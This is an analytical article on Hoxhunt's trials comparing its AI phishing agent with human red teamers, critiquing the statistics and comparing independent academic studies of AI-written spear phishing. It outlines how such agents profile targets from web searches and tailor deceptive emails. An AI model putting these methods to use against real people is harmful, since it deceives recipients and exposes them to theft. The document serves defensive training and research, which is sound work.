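# Hoxhunt's 2025 finding that an AI phishing agent beat human red teamers

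## What Hoxhunt tested and found, 2023 to 2025

In April 2025 Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that sells phishing training to employers, reported that emails from its AI agent had drawn more clicks than emails from its own human experts. Recipients clicked the link in 2.78% of the AI emails and 2.25% of the human ones, making the AI's click rate about 24% higher, according to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). The humans had won a simpler version of the contest two years earlier.

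### Phishing and phishing training

A phishing email is a deceptive message meant to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up information such as a password. In generic phishing, many people get the same message, such as a false delivery notice or an invoice for something they never bought. A spear phishing email is written for one person and uses facts about them, such as their job or the software their employer uses. More plausible and specific messages tend to fool more people but take longer to write, so criminals weigh the extra victims against the extra time. A machine that could write a good personal email in seconds would change that calculation, so security companies began testing language models on the task.

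Organisations can test their staff with phishing simulations, which are harmless imitations of phishing emails. They can also hire a red team, specialists who attack an organisation as a criminal would to find its weaknesses. In Hoxhunt's trials, "red team" means the company's own employees who write phishing simulations.

Mika Aalto, Karri Kurunmäki, Pasi Salo and Pyry Åvist started Hoxhunt in Helsinki in 2016. Aalto is the chief executive. Åvist is the chief technology officer and has been the public spokesman for the AI trials. The company had more than 200 employees in August 2025, and its customers include the chipmaker Qualcomm and the telecoms operator Swisscom. Its main product is a training platform that sends simulated attacks to a customer's employees year-round and adapts them to each person.

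The simulations first have to get past the customer's own defences. The setup instructions in Hoxhunt's *Ensuring mail delivery* have administrators of Microsoft's email service add a rule that forces the training emails into the main inbox, where they appear among ordinary mail. An optional step exempts their links and attachments from scanning. Employees who suspect a message are supposed to press a Hoxhunt button in their email program. If the message was a simulation, Hoxhunt follows up with a short lesson about that email. If it was a real threat, the report can go to the employer's security team. New simulations arrive every ten days and get harder as the employee improves.

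Hoxhunt counts a simulation as a success if the employee reports it, a miss if they do nothing, and a failure if they click the link. The failure rate, which other studies call the click rate, is the share of simulations in which the employee clicks, so a high failure rate means the phishing worked.

Training greatly reduces the failure rate. Hoxhunt's own annual review, *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), puts the rate at about 20% among employees who have not yet used the platform. After twelve months of training, the average is 3%, and employees report 67% of the simulations they receive. Nearly all the overall failure rates in the trials are between 2% and 3%, close to the average for trained employees.

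### The 2023 trial: one prompt, one afternoon

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Large language models are AI systems trained on text that can write and answer in ordinary language. Security chiefs among Hoxhunt's customers wanted to know how dangerous ChatGPT was, so the company set up an experiment to find out.

Hoxhunt gave the same prompt for a phishing email to its human writers and to ChatGPT, which then used the GPT-3.5 model. Each side had one afternoon. They produced four pairs of emails, each with one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and Hoxhunt sent them to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries through its normal training programme. All eight were simple text messages with little branding or graphics. ChatGPT could not then copy a company's logo or build a fake login page, so Hoxhunt did not let its writers do either, and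 the test compared little more than the writing.

The humans clearly beat ChatGPT. Of the users who got a human-written email, 4.2% clicked, compared with 2.9% of those who got one written by ChatGPT. This 1.3-percentage-point gap appears in later accounts of the trial both as a human rate about 45% higher than the AI rate and as an AI rate 31% lower than the human rate.

Training affected failure rates more than whether a human or an AI wrote the email. They were above 14% among less trained users and between 2% and 4% among experienced ones, and training helped against both kinds of email. Swedish users had the widest gap in click rates between human and AI emails, and their click rate on the human emails was the highest in the trial. ChatGPT's emails were most effective against Americans.

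Hoxhunt wanted "certain members of the information security community" to "dial down" their fear of ChatGPT, and it told customers they did not need to rebuild their training around the chatbot. But it cautioned that its staff had not yet learned to write good prompts, and that better ones would probably have produced better phishing. It also cautioned that the experiment predated GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and it expected the gap between humans and AI to close.

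Hoxhunt announced the result the next day in a press release headed "Humans 1, AI 0", which said that humans had outperformed AI by 69%. The company's longer write-up gives both this figure and the correct one of around 45%. The 69% seems to come from dividing the wrong way round, since 2.9 is 69% of 4.2. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds humans beat ChatGPT when creating phishing attacks* (2023) repeated the 69% figure, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Humans Still More Effective Than ChatGPT at Phishing* gave 44.8%. Aalto told SiliconANGLE that the results showed existing training programmes to be effective against AI-assisted phishing.

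### JKR, the agent

For the next round, Hoxhunt replaced the single prompt with an AI agent, software in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. The company's internal name for the agent was JKR, short for "Joker" according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*.

JKR started with facts about the recipient and could tailor an email to that person. Hoxhunt lists the person's role and country, followed by "etc.", without specifying the other facts. In 2023, by contrast, ChatGPT had written four emails for more than 50,000 people.

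The agent then either wrote a new attack, with instructions to make a click on the link as likely as possible, or reworked a human-written attack to make it more targeted and effective. Hoxhunt used similar starting prompts for both tasks. Some of the AI emails in the comparison were therefore based on human drafts, and Hoxhunt published only one failure rate for the agent across both tasks.

Hoxhunt kept changing JKR during the research. It calls this process "Evolves" and describes it as continuous refinement of the agent's models and prompts, which it says made the attacks more sophisticated and harder to detect. The March 2025 JKR was therefore a later version than the November 2024 one. Hoxhunt did not disclose which language models either version used or what evidence guided the revisions.

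Because the emails went to real employees of paying customers, Hoxhunt used what it calls monitoring loops to check the output of its agent, JKR, against ethical guidelines. Hoxhunt says that keeping JKR within the set limits caused "some challenges" and that the validation process dealt with them.

Emails that passed went out over the ordinary platform, where they replaced simulations from the company's library of ready-made attacks. Hoxhunt selected the recipients from its customers' employees and puts the user group for the experiment at 2.5 million people. That number has appeared in much of the publicity. The number of emails that JKR produced is far smaller: 70,000 in each trial. (The 2025 report also attaches a user base of "over 2.5 million" to the 2023 trial, for which the original write-up has 53,127 recipients.)

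Hoxhunt later put a version of the agent on sale, and its descriptions of that version give a little more detail about how such an agent works. According to Hoxhunt's *Summer Release 2025* (2025), the agent identifies the target, analyses the context, plans the attack and only then writes the email. Hoxhunt's product page, *Fight AI with AI*, adds that the agent gives each simulation its own combination of cover story, supposed sender, lure and tone, and sets the difficulty by the employee's training history. On that page, Hoxhunt promises customers "the same AI models and techniques that beat human red teams", but it is hard to tell from this how closely the commercial agent matches the one in the trials.

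### November 2024 and March 2025

In the November 2024 trial, employees clicked 2.1% of JKR's emails and 2.3% of the red team's. The humans' lead had shrunk from an earlier 1.3 percentage points to 0.2. Hoxhunt reports that the AI's rate was 10% lower than the humans', though the rounded rates give roughly 9%.

The overall results were nearly tied, but they varied with users' training. JKR outperformed the red team against novices, which Hoxhunt attributed to better-written emails. Against people with more than six months of training, the human emails were, in the company's words, "much more effective".

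JKR overtook the red team in the next trial, which Hoxhunt dates to March 2025 in most places and to February in others. The failure rate for JKR's emails rose to 2.78%, while the red team's barely changed at 2.25%, giving the AI a lead of 0.53 percentage points. On 70,000 emails, 2.78% is about 1,950 clicks. JKR was now at least as effective as the red team at every level of user skill, so the humans had lost their advantage with experienced users. Hoxhunt gave no separate rates for novices and trained users in either trial, so the size of the shift within each group is unknown.

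| Trial | Source of the AI emails | Scale | AI failure rate | Human failure rate | AI relative to human (Hoxhunt's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), one prompt | 53,127 users, eight emails | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | JKR | 70,000 AI simulations | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% lower |
| March 2025 | JKR, after further revision | 70,000 AI simulations | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

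Hoxhunt sums up the last column as a 55% improvement, the difference between 31% below the humans and 24% above them. It tells readers to give that relative figure more weight than the failure rates themselves. The method changed between 2023 and 2024, from a chatbot with one prompt to an agent with information about its targets, and the company accepts that the 2023 rates are not an "apples to apples" reference point for the later ones.

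Hoxhunt has since run at least one more round of tests. According to the July 2026 version of its product page, AI agents beat elite red teams again in that year's testing, but the page gives no rates.

### The "Skynet Moment"

In 2023 Hoxhunt told its customers to stay calm, but it opened its April 2025 report by announcing that AI had "reached its Skynet Moment for social engineering". Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Hoxhunt said the result might be a turning point for security threats as a whole and predicted that criminals would widely adopt such agents. It also urged employers to replace training that exists mainly to satisfy compliance rules with adaptive training, which Hoxhunt sells. In a box at the end of the report, it told readers they could already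 buy the agent.

Hoxhunt continued to promote the trial for months. Its June webinar, *Applying Agentic AI in Spear Phishing and Cyber Training* (2025), offered results from "the largest AI phishing experiment ever conducted". The company also covered the trial on its podcast, with Åvist as the guest. That episode, *AI Phishing Attacks Now 24% More Effective Than Humans*, gives the number of simulations as "50,000+", while the report gives 70,000.

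Trade journalists covered the story within days and mostly kept to the relative figures. SecurityWeek led with the 55% improvement, reported the AI's move from 31% behind to 24% ahead, and called 2025 "the real shocker". Security Boulevard's *In a Social Engineering Showdown* (2025) repeated the Skynet line and said the finding should alarm security professionals even if it did not surprise them. Its outside comment came from executives at other security companies, including Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, who said that humans adapt better to a particular target, whereas AI agents "can operate at scale and never need to sleep". Sjouwerman (2025) of KnowBe4, a competitor that also sells phishing training, repeated all three relative figures on 16 April in *AI-Powered Spear Phishing Can Now Outperform Human Attackers*.

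Some news coverage misreported the results. SecureWorld's *AI Outsmarts 'Elite' Red Teams in New Era of Phishing, Cyber Defense* (2025) treated a lower failure rate as better for the attacker, so it placed the AI's 2.78% "just behind" the humans' 2.25%, contradicting its own headline. It also said the AI's success rose steadily, although the AI's failure rate fell between the first trial and the second. SC Media's brief *Human red teams outdone by AI agents in phishing* gave the human lead in 2023 as 24%, apparently confusing it with the AI's lead in 2025.

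In *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing*, a short and friendly note from May 2025, the analyst firm Osterman Research observed that the click rate on human-written phishing had almost halved in two years, from 4.2% to 2.25%. The AI rate in 2025 was still slightly below ChatGPT's rate in 2023.

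## What the company's figures can and cannot show

### The size of the lead

Hoxhunt's headline figure of 24% is a relative difference, calculated by dividing the AI's click rate by the humans' and subtracting one. The absolute difference is 0.53 percentage points. JKR's emails drew about 28 clicks per 1,000 and the red team's drew 22 or 23, so a criminal who switched from the human emails to the AI ones would gain about five clicks per 1,000. At that rate, a gang that sends millions of emails would gain many extra victims. An employer that sent one AI email to each of 500 staff would see two or three more clicks than with the human emails.

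Hoxhunt puts the AI agent's lead at 24%, 23.8% and 23.3% in different parts of its report. This inconsistency is harmless because the company rounded the click rates to two decimal places, and the lead calculated from the unrounded rates could be anywhere from 23.1% to 24.1%.

A bigger problem is the "55% improvement", which adds the 31% deficit of 2023 to the 24% lead of 2025. The sum is a number of percentage points, not a percentage improvement. The AI's click rate was 0.69 times the human rate in 2023 and 1.24 times the human rate in 2025, so the ratio rose by 79%. Hoxhunt also reported a "-142% decline" for the humans, using a different method. The humans went from 44.8% ahead to 19% behind, a drop of 63.8 points, which is 142% of 44.8. The ratio of the human rate to the AI rate actually fell by 44%.

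The AI's click rate fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, while the human red teamers' rate fell by 46%, so the AI pulled ahead only because the human rate dropped. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, JKR would have finished 34% behind in March 2025, slightly worse than ChatGPT's result in 2023. The "55% improvement" therefore does not mean that AI phishing now fools 55% more people than it did, although SecurityWeek presented it that way.

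Osterman Research attributed the fall in the human rate to people becoming almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing. Better detection may explain part of the fall, since all the recipients were in Hoxhunt's training programme. But the emails changed as well, which is why Hoxhunt prefers the ratio between the AI and human rates. The ratio cancels out anything that affects both rates equally, such as better training across the whole user base, but not a change that helps only one side. One such change came between 2023 and 2024, when the AI went from sharing a prompt with the humans to receiving facts about each recipient. Hoxhunt's warning that the 2023 rates are not comparable with the later ones therefore applies to the 55% too.

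The two later trials are easier to compare because JKR wrote the AI emails in both. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI's rate rose by about a third while the red team's hardly changed, as one would expect if Hoxhunt's revisions to JKR worked. The figures are much stronger evidence that the AI improved over that winter than that it improved over two years.

### Could the lead be luck?

Two sets of equally good emails will rarely draw the same number of clicks. Statisticians compare the gap with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone typically produces. If the emails are equally good, a gap of more than two standard errors occurs about one time in twenty.

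The calculation needs the number of emails on each side, and Hoxhunt published only the AI's. Suppose the red team's emails also numbered 70,000, and that each recipient's decision to click was independent of everyone else's. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.0278 × 0.9722 / 70,000 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 70,000) ≈ 0.00084,

or 0.084 percentage points. The gap of 0.53 points is about six times as large, and luck would almost never produce it.

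Clicks are not independent, however. People who get the same email are all reacting to the same wording and the same cover story, so one very convincing message can add hundreds of clicks at once. People at the same company use the same software, have had similar training and may warn each other. When clicks come in clusters like this, 70,000 emails carry less information than 70,000 separate tests would. The effective sample size is approximately

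n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of emails, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between clicks in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone in the cluster acts alike.

Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Hoxhunt reports on its product page that employees of one customer, the vehicle seller Copart, completed 202,992 simulations built from 963 variants, or about 211 people per variant. With clusters of that size, a correlation of only 0.043 would cut the effective sample from 70,000 to 7,000. The standard error would roughly triple, and the March 2025 gap would equal only two standard errors.

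| Assumed number of human emails | Assumed clustering | Standard error (percentage points) | March 2025 gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | None | 0.08 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.16 | 3.3 |
| 70,000 | Tenfold loss of effective sample | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | Tenfold loss of effective sample | 0.51 | 1.0 |

Cutting the effective sample size tenfold is probably too severe for the emails from JKR, Hoxhunt's AI agent. If JKR wrote a separate email for each person, no two recipients were reacting to the same text, although they could still share an employer. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the March 2025 result, but only Hoxhunt could rule it out, because it knows who received which email.

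The earlier trials are weaker evidence. The November 2024 gap of 0.2 points is about 2.6 standard errors on the most generous assumptions, but less than one if the effective sample size is ten times smaller, so that trial is best treated as a draw. In 2023 each side had only four emails, so one unusually good human email could have produced much of the humans' lead.

### Other explanations for the extra clicks

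Even if the gap is real, JKR may not have written better phishing emails than the red team, because the two sets of emails may have gone to different kinds of people. Hoxhunt says it selected the users from its platform, but doesn't say how it decided who would get an AI email and who would get a human one. Random assignment would have made the two groups alike. Without it, even small differences between the groups could matter, because training has a large effect on clicking. If novices click 14% of emails and experienced users 3%, roughly as in Hoxhunt's 2023 trial, then a group with five percentage points more novices will have a click rate about 0.55 points higher, which is JKR's entire lead. Clicking also varies by occupation. Baker and Cartier report that communications staff have a failure rate 40% higher than that of finance staff.

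JKR's results at every level of user skill compare people of similar skill, which removes the problem of the extra novices but not differences in job, country or employer.

The platform's own rules could also have distorted the comparison. Hoxhunt tells users that their next simulation will be harder after they report one and easier after they fail one. This pulls the failure rate towards a level that Hoxhunt considers good for learning. If the red team's emails went out under this system and JKR's did not, the humans' 2.25% partly reflects how hard Hoxhunt wanted the training to be.

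This could explain why, in November 2024, JKR did better against novices and the red team did better against experienced users. An AI that sent everyone emails of medium difficulty would produce the same pattern without writing better than the red team, because it would be competing with easy human emails for novices and hard ones for experienced users. The March 2025 result is harder to explain this way, because JKR was by then level or ahead among experienced users too. Its emails had probably become more effective.

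Users might also have clicked JKR's emails more often because those emails were unfamiliar. Hoxhunt says on its product page that most phishing programmes reuse a small library of templates, so employees learn to recognise "the test rather than the threat", and the human emails in the trials seem to have come from Hoxhunt's own library. But Hoxhunt was describing the industry in general, and the Copart figures suggest that its own library is large. The November 2024 result also counts against this explanation. Experienced users have seen the most templates, so they should have been the hardest to fool with human emails, but the red team did best against them.

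The two sides may also have had different goals. Hoxhunt instructed JKR to make a click as likely as possible, whereas a training library has to teach people about many kinds of attack, including some that few people fall for. According to Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026), simulations that imitate internal messages, such as notices from HR or IT, have a failure rate of 7.4%, the highest of any theme. Baker and Cartier give rates of up to 24% for simulated calendar invitations. If people click on other emails about 2% of the time, JKR's entire lead could have come from using a share of fake internal messages ten percentage points higher than the red team's.

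Picking a theme that works is part of a phisher's skill, so winning this way would be fair if the red team had the same freedom and goal. In 2023 both sides worked from one prompt, which kept the contest even. For the later trials, Hoxhunt describes JKR's instructions but not the humans'. In *Phishing Simulation Best Practices*, updated in December 2026, Hoxhunt says that click rates depend on how hard the email is to spot. It tells customers to "compare like with like" and recommends rating that difficulty on the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST, but it published no such ratings for the trials.

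Hoxhunt does not say whether the same limits on content applied to JKR and the human red team. The commercial version of the agent runs in Spicy Mode, a setting for the hardest simulations, which users can opt into once they reach a certain level. A Hoxhunt handout says that this mode trains people to detect attacks that "prey on psychological distress". If JKR had worked under those looser rules in the trials while the red team kept to the ordinary ones, it would have had nastier material to use. JKR probably did not work only in Spicy Mode, since Hoxhunt reports results for novices, who would not have qualified.

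### Personal facts and human drafts

The most obvious difference between the two sets of emails is that JKR used information about each recipient to write its own. Hoxhunt's system also matches the ordinary simulations to the user's role and location, but it picks from ready-made emails instead of writing one for each person. A human expert with the same information as JKR and enough time might have matched it or done better.

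For a criminal who wants to know which method catches more people for a given effort, personalisation is a legitimate advantage of the AI, because no red team could write 70,000 individual emails. But the comparison is unfair as a test of whether AI is the better writer or manipulator, because the AI also had more information than the human red teamers. Hoxhunt's trials cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of the information, though a university experiment has done so.

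JKR also had help from humans, since some of its emails were reworked human drafts. Hoxhunt did not say how many of the 70,000 were reworked. If half were, and people clicked 3.3% of them, the emails JKR wrote from scratch would need a click rate of only about 2.25%, the same as the red team's, to produce the overall 2.78%. It is equally possible that the new emails did better than the reworked ones. Separate rates for the two groups would show which is true. For the reworked emails, it would be most useful to compare them with the original drafts, sent to similar people, to show what the AI had added.

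### What a click leaves out

The trials counted clicks, but a criminal usually needs more, such as a password typed into a fake login page or a payment to the wrong account. In its guide to simulations, Hoxhunt tells customers that the action counted as a failure should match the attacker's real aim. With a fake invoice, for example, an employee should fail for approving the payment, not just for clicking. Hoxhunt calls click rate a secondary signal and prefers to track how many people report an email and how quickly.

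Hoxhunt also tracked whether employees reported the emails in the trials, but did not publish the results, which could change how the AI agent compares with the human red teamers. An email that draws slightly more clicks but prompts many more employees to alert the security team may do less damage, because the team can remove it from other inboxes.

Security software may have made some of the clicks. According to the same guide, it sometimes opens links automatically, which registers false failures. If this happened equally often with both kinds of email, the gap would still be 0.53 percentage points, but the relative lead would look smaller than it was. For example, if software accounted for half a percentage point of each rate, the true rates would be 2.28% and 1.75%, and JKR's lead would be 30%. If software treated the two kinds of email differently, it could bias the result in either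 direction.

Everyone in the trials was a Hoxhunt trainee. Osterman Research said it would have been "even more interesting" to run the same study on people who had taken conventional, compliance-based training. JKR's lead might be larger among such people, given its early success with novices, but that is a guess. Hoxhunt concludes that compliance-based training "falls short" against AI phishing agents, but its report includes no comparison of the two kinds of training to support this.

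### Hoxhunt's stake in the result

Hoxhunt built the agent, employed the red team, chose the recipients, counted the clicks and now sells the agent. That does not make the figures wrong, and few other organisations could send this many simulations to people at work. But outsiders can check almost nothing, because the company has released no data, margins of error or sample emails from the 2024 and 2025 trials.

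Hoxhunt has also said little about the human red team. The 2025 report calls it "elite" but doesn't give the number of writers, their experience or the time they spent. In 2023 Hoxhunt had credited the human emails to its "content operations and red teams", which suggests that people who normally write training material took part. A quotation about the trial on the company's podcast page says that the agents "beat the best human-crafted phish", but the published figures are averages. A team whose emails average 2.25% may well have individual emails that do far better than 2.78%.

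Hoxhunt kept revising JKR and describes March 2025 as the first time AI came out ahead in over two years of testing. It does not say how many rounds it ran or whether the red team had a similar chance to learn from its results. When a company tests repeatedly and announces the first win, that win is more likely than a typical round to include some luck. The luck would matter little if the true gap were six standard errors but quite a lot if it were two.

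Hoxhunt has described the size of the trials inconsistently. The lower count of simulations on its podcast page hardly affects the statistics: with 50,000 emails on each side, and assuming independent clicks, the gap between the AI and human results would still be more than five standard errors. The user base of 2.5 million given for the 2023 trial is plainly a mistake, because Hoxhunt wrote at the time that its whole platform served 1.5 million people. Hoxhunt advertised its June 2025 webinar with results "spanning millions of users", but the 70,000 AI emails in each of the later trials can have reached at most 70,000 people, under 3% of the 2.5 million in the user group.

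Hoxhunt published and widely publicised the 2023 result, in which AI lost, and included AI's narrow loss of November 2024 in its 2025 report. A company determined to frighten customers about AI would have kept quiet about both. This is some evidence of good faith, but not strong evidence, because Hoxhunt could use either outcome in its marketing. It told customers that its kind of training already protected them when the humans won, and that they needed training with AI agents when the AI won.

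A repeat of the trial would be better evidence than any of these clues. In May 2025 Osterman Research said that if Hoxhunt ran another comparison in six months, the AI's new click rate would be the most interesting figure. A rate above 2.78% would suggest that the agents were still improving faster than their targets, while a lower rate would suggest that people were learning to spot them. Hoxhunt claims on its product page that AI won in its 2026 testing, and cites its 2026 trends report as the source. But Baker and Cartier describe no contest between AI and a red team in the web edition of that report, and Hoxhunt does not list one among the key findings on the download page. Hoxhunt gives no click rate, sample size or date for the new test in any of these places, so it is still unclear whether the AI's click rate has risen or fallen.

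## Independent experiments comparing AI and human phishing

Hoxhunt's AI agent, JKR, differed from the human red team both in being a machine and in using facts about each recipient to write a separate email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested these two differences separately on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They presented their study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The employees received four kinds of email: generic phishing by a human, generic phishing by an AI, spear phishing by a human and spear phishing by an AI.

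| Type of email | Click rate, human-written | Click rate, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing | 24.2% | 10.0% |

Generic emails performed about the same whether a human or an AI wrote them. Personal facts made a large difference for both, but when the human and the AI had the same facts, the human's emails did more than twice as well.

### How the Braunschweig test worked

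The researchers began with a list of staff email addresses, as a criminal might, and searched the web for each one. They found public information on 4,010 people and picked 100 at random to receive spear phishing emails written by a human. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote each email, spending five minutes reading five websites about the person and two minutes writing. The 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes.

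AI-written spear phishing emails went to another 3,310 people who had public information available about them. Language models read the first five search results for each person, condensed them into a profile and wrote an email based on it. The human and the AI chose from the same invented senders, so their emails had similar themes, such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate.

Each side used a single generic email for all recipients. Most of these emails went to the 3,731 employees with no public information about them, but the researchers also sent them to 600 people with some, to check whether the two groups behaved differently.

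### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues write that AI spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, giving a factor of 2.74. That figure is too high for AI alone. It seems to come from dividing the click rate for all spear phishing, including the very successful human-written emails, by the rate for all generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives the AI's advantage as three times in one place and 2.4 times in another.

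The comparison also mixes different groups of people. Employees without public information clicked less often on the same generic emails, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. The 600 employees who had public information but received a generic email are a fairer baseline. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9%. Employees with public information who were sent AI spear-phishing emails clicked on 10.4% of those that arrived (the 10.0% in the table is a share of emails sent). On this comparison, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, still far more than chance would explain.

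More information about the target did not help the AI. The researchers split recipients into three groups by profile length. The click rate on personalised emails was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for people with the longest. Personalisation added almost nothing for the last group, whose click rate on generic emails was 5.5%. People with short profiles clicked on generic emails about as often, so greater caution does not seem to explain why people with long profiles clicked on fewer personalised ones.

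The researchers think the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off topic instead of using a few concrete details. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one. Well-known academics may also receive so many real invitations from strangers that they ignore most of them.

### How far to trust the human's win

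Only 99 of the human-written spear-phishing emails arrived, and recipients clicked on 24 of them. The true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's rate, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. A bigger worry is that one researcher wrote all of the emails. Another expert might have done much better or worse, so the experiment can't show how well humans do in general.

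The researchers deliberately used weaker AI models. They assumed a criminal would want to keep the work private, so they chose small open models that run on a local machine, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They call the AI's result a lower bound, and ChatGPT did produce better profiles than the local models in a small trial with volunteers. They also treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That does not follow, because a human could do better with more than seven minutes per target, and a model could outperform a human.

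The tie on generic emails is hard to interpret because the two sides used different lures. The human email was a password reset adapted from the university's earlier training, so some staff may have recognised it. The AI email invited staff to take a survey about internal communication. Each side used only one email, so a weaker lure could have offset better writing.

All the staff knew phishing simulations were coming. A week before the first email, the researchers sent training material and told people not to click on suspicious links even if they thought the message was part of the exercise. This probably lowered all four click rates without favouring either author. The emails also bypassed the spam filter, but this made little difference, because the university's defences flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested against them.

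The comparison closest to Hoxhunt's is between the AI's spear phishing and the human's generic email. Among people about whom public information was available, the AI won by 10.4% to 4.9%. So an AI that tailors its emails can beat a human who does not, even if it would lose to the same human on equal terms. JKR may have beaten the red team for the same reason. Its lead was much smaller, possibly because Hoxhunt's ordinary simulations already take account of a person's role and location.

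### The tie at 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller and better-known experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Fully automated AI emails and an email by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct.

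The AI emails came from an agent that searched the web for each participant, built a profile and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the message. The profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had made the search easier by giving their university and field when they signed up. About 40% of those who received AI emails said the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' email.

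The experts were the researchers themselves. They wrote one email offering places on interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to all 24 people in their group. As in Hoxhunt's trials, only the AI tailored its messages. The researchers separately timed themselves doing the agent's whole job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes each, but no participant received an email made that way.

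A formatting mistake makes the tie harder to interpret. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports that the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails extended through the rest of the message, making a large block of text clickable. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues rightly say that these numbers are too small to prove anything about the mistake. The tie is also uncertain, because with about 25 people in each group, either side's true click rate could have been more than 25 percentage points higher. The effect of the human corrections is just as hard to judge, since the AI emails drew 14 clicks with them and 14 without.

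These click rates are roughly 20 times Hoxhunt's, mainly because of who received the emails and what they expected. Heiding's participants had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they expected personal messages from strangers. Nobody had warned them about phishing. The offers of research work also suited an audience of students and academics. Hoxhunt's recipients were employees in regular phishing training. Even the ordinary scam email in Heiding's trial had a 12% click rate, when the researchers had expected less than 5%.

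People also cite the 54% and 12% figures as if they described real attacks, often crediting Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*. In *SoK*, a survey of research on AI phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an industry report for the same numbers and present them as the click rates of "AI-enabled phishing operations" and traditional campaigns. Both numbers exactly match the results for Heiding's fully automated and scam groups, so they probably come from that study, although the match alone does not prove it. If they do, the 54% represents 14 clicks by university volunteers and does not measure how successful criminals are.

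### Earlier tests and other trials

The same research group had found the year before that humans outperformed AI. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 participants emails offering Starbucks gift cards. The click rate was 19–28% for an existing scam email, 30–44% for one written by GPT-4 and 69–79% for one that humans wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. It was 43–81% when GPT-4 and the V-Triad were combined. One of the researchers, Arun Vishwanath, had developed the V-Triad, so the human side had unusually expert help, while GPT-4 worked from a one-sentence request.

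Between that study and the 2024 one, the AI went from far behind the humans to level with them. The researchers took this as a sign of how quickly models were improving, but they had also changed how they used the models. By 2024, their instructions ran to over 2,000 characters and included the persuasion techniques that had helped the humans. The AI also wrote to each person separately. Hoxhunt made a similar change between its first and second trials. In both cases, it is impossible to tell how much of the AI's progress came from better models and how much from better use of them.

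In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues ran a more even comparison on 9,129 employees of a large American university. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from identical prompts, without researching individual recipients. The researchers then lightly edited the human drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, as if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

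| Story in the email | Click rate, human-written | Click rate, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Reservation of glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4's overall lead came entirely from the eclipse email. The researchers mark that lead as statistically significant, but their test value of 1.84 is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. An email's story affected clicks far more than its author did. A request from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as a job offer, regardless of who wrote the emails. This supports the suspicion that a different mix of themes could have produced JKR's lead.

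Bethany and colleagues also recorded what people did after clicking, which Hoxhunt did not publish. About 44% of those who clicked entered data on the fake page, and the share was almost identical for human and AI emails. At least in this trial, comparing clicks alone did not favor either type of email.

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study at Brigham Young University in Utah, tested text messages instead of emails. GPT-4 and student volunteers with no experience of phishing wrote personal messages to the same 25 people, using the same facts about them. The recipients, who knew it was a study, each ranked 12 messages and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a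 small group. They could not tell which messages came from the AI. The study did not measure actual clicks, and even a clear win over hurried beginners would be weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with experts.

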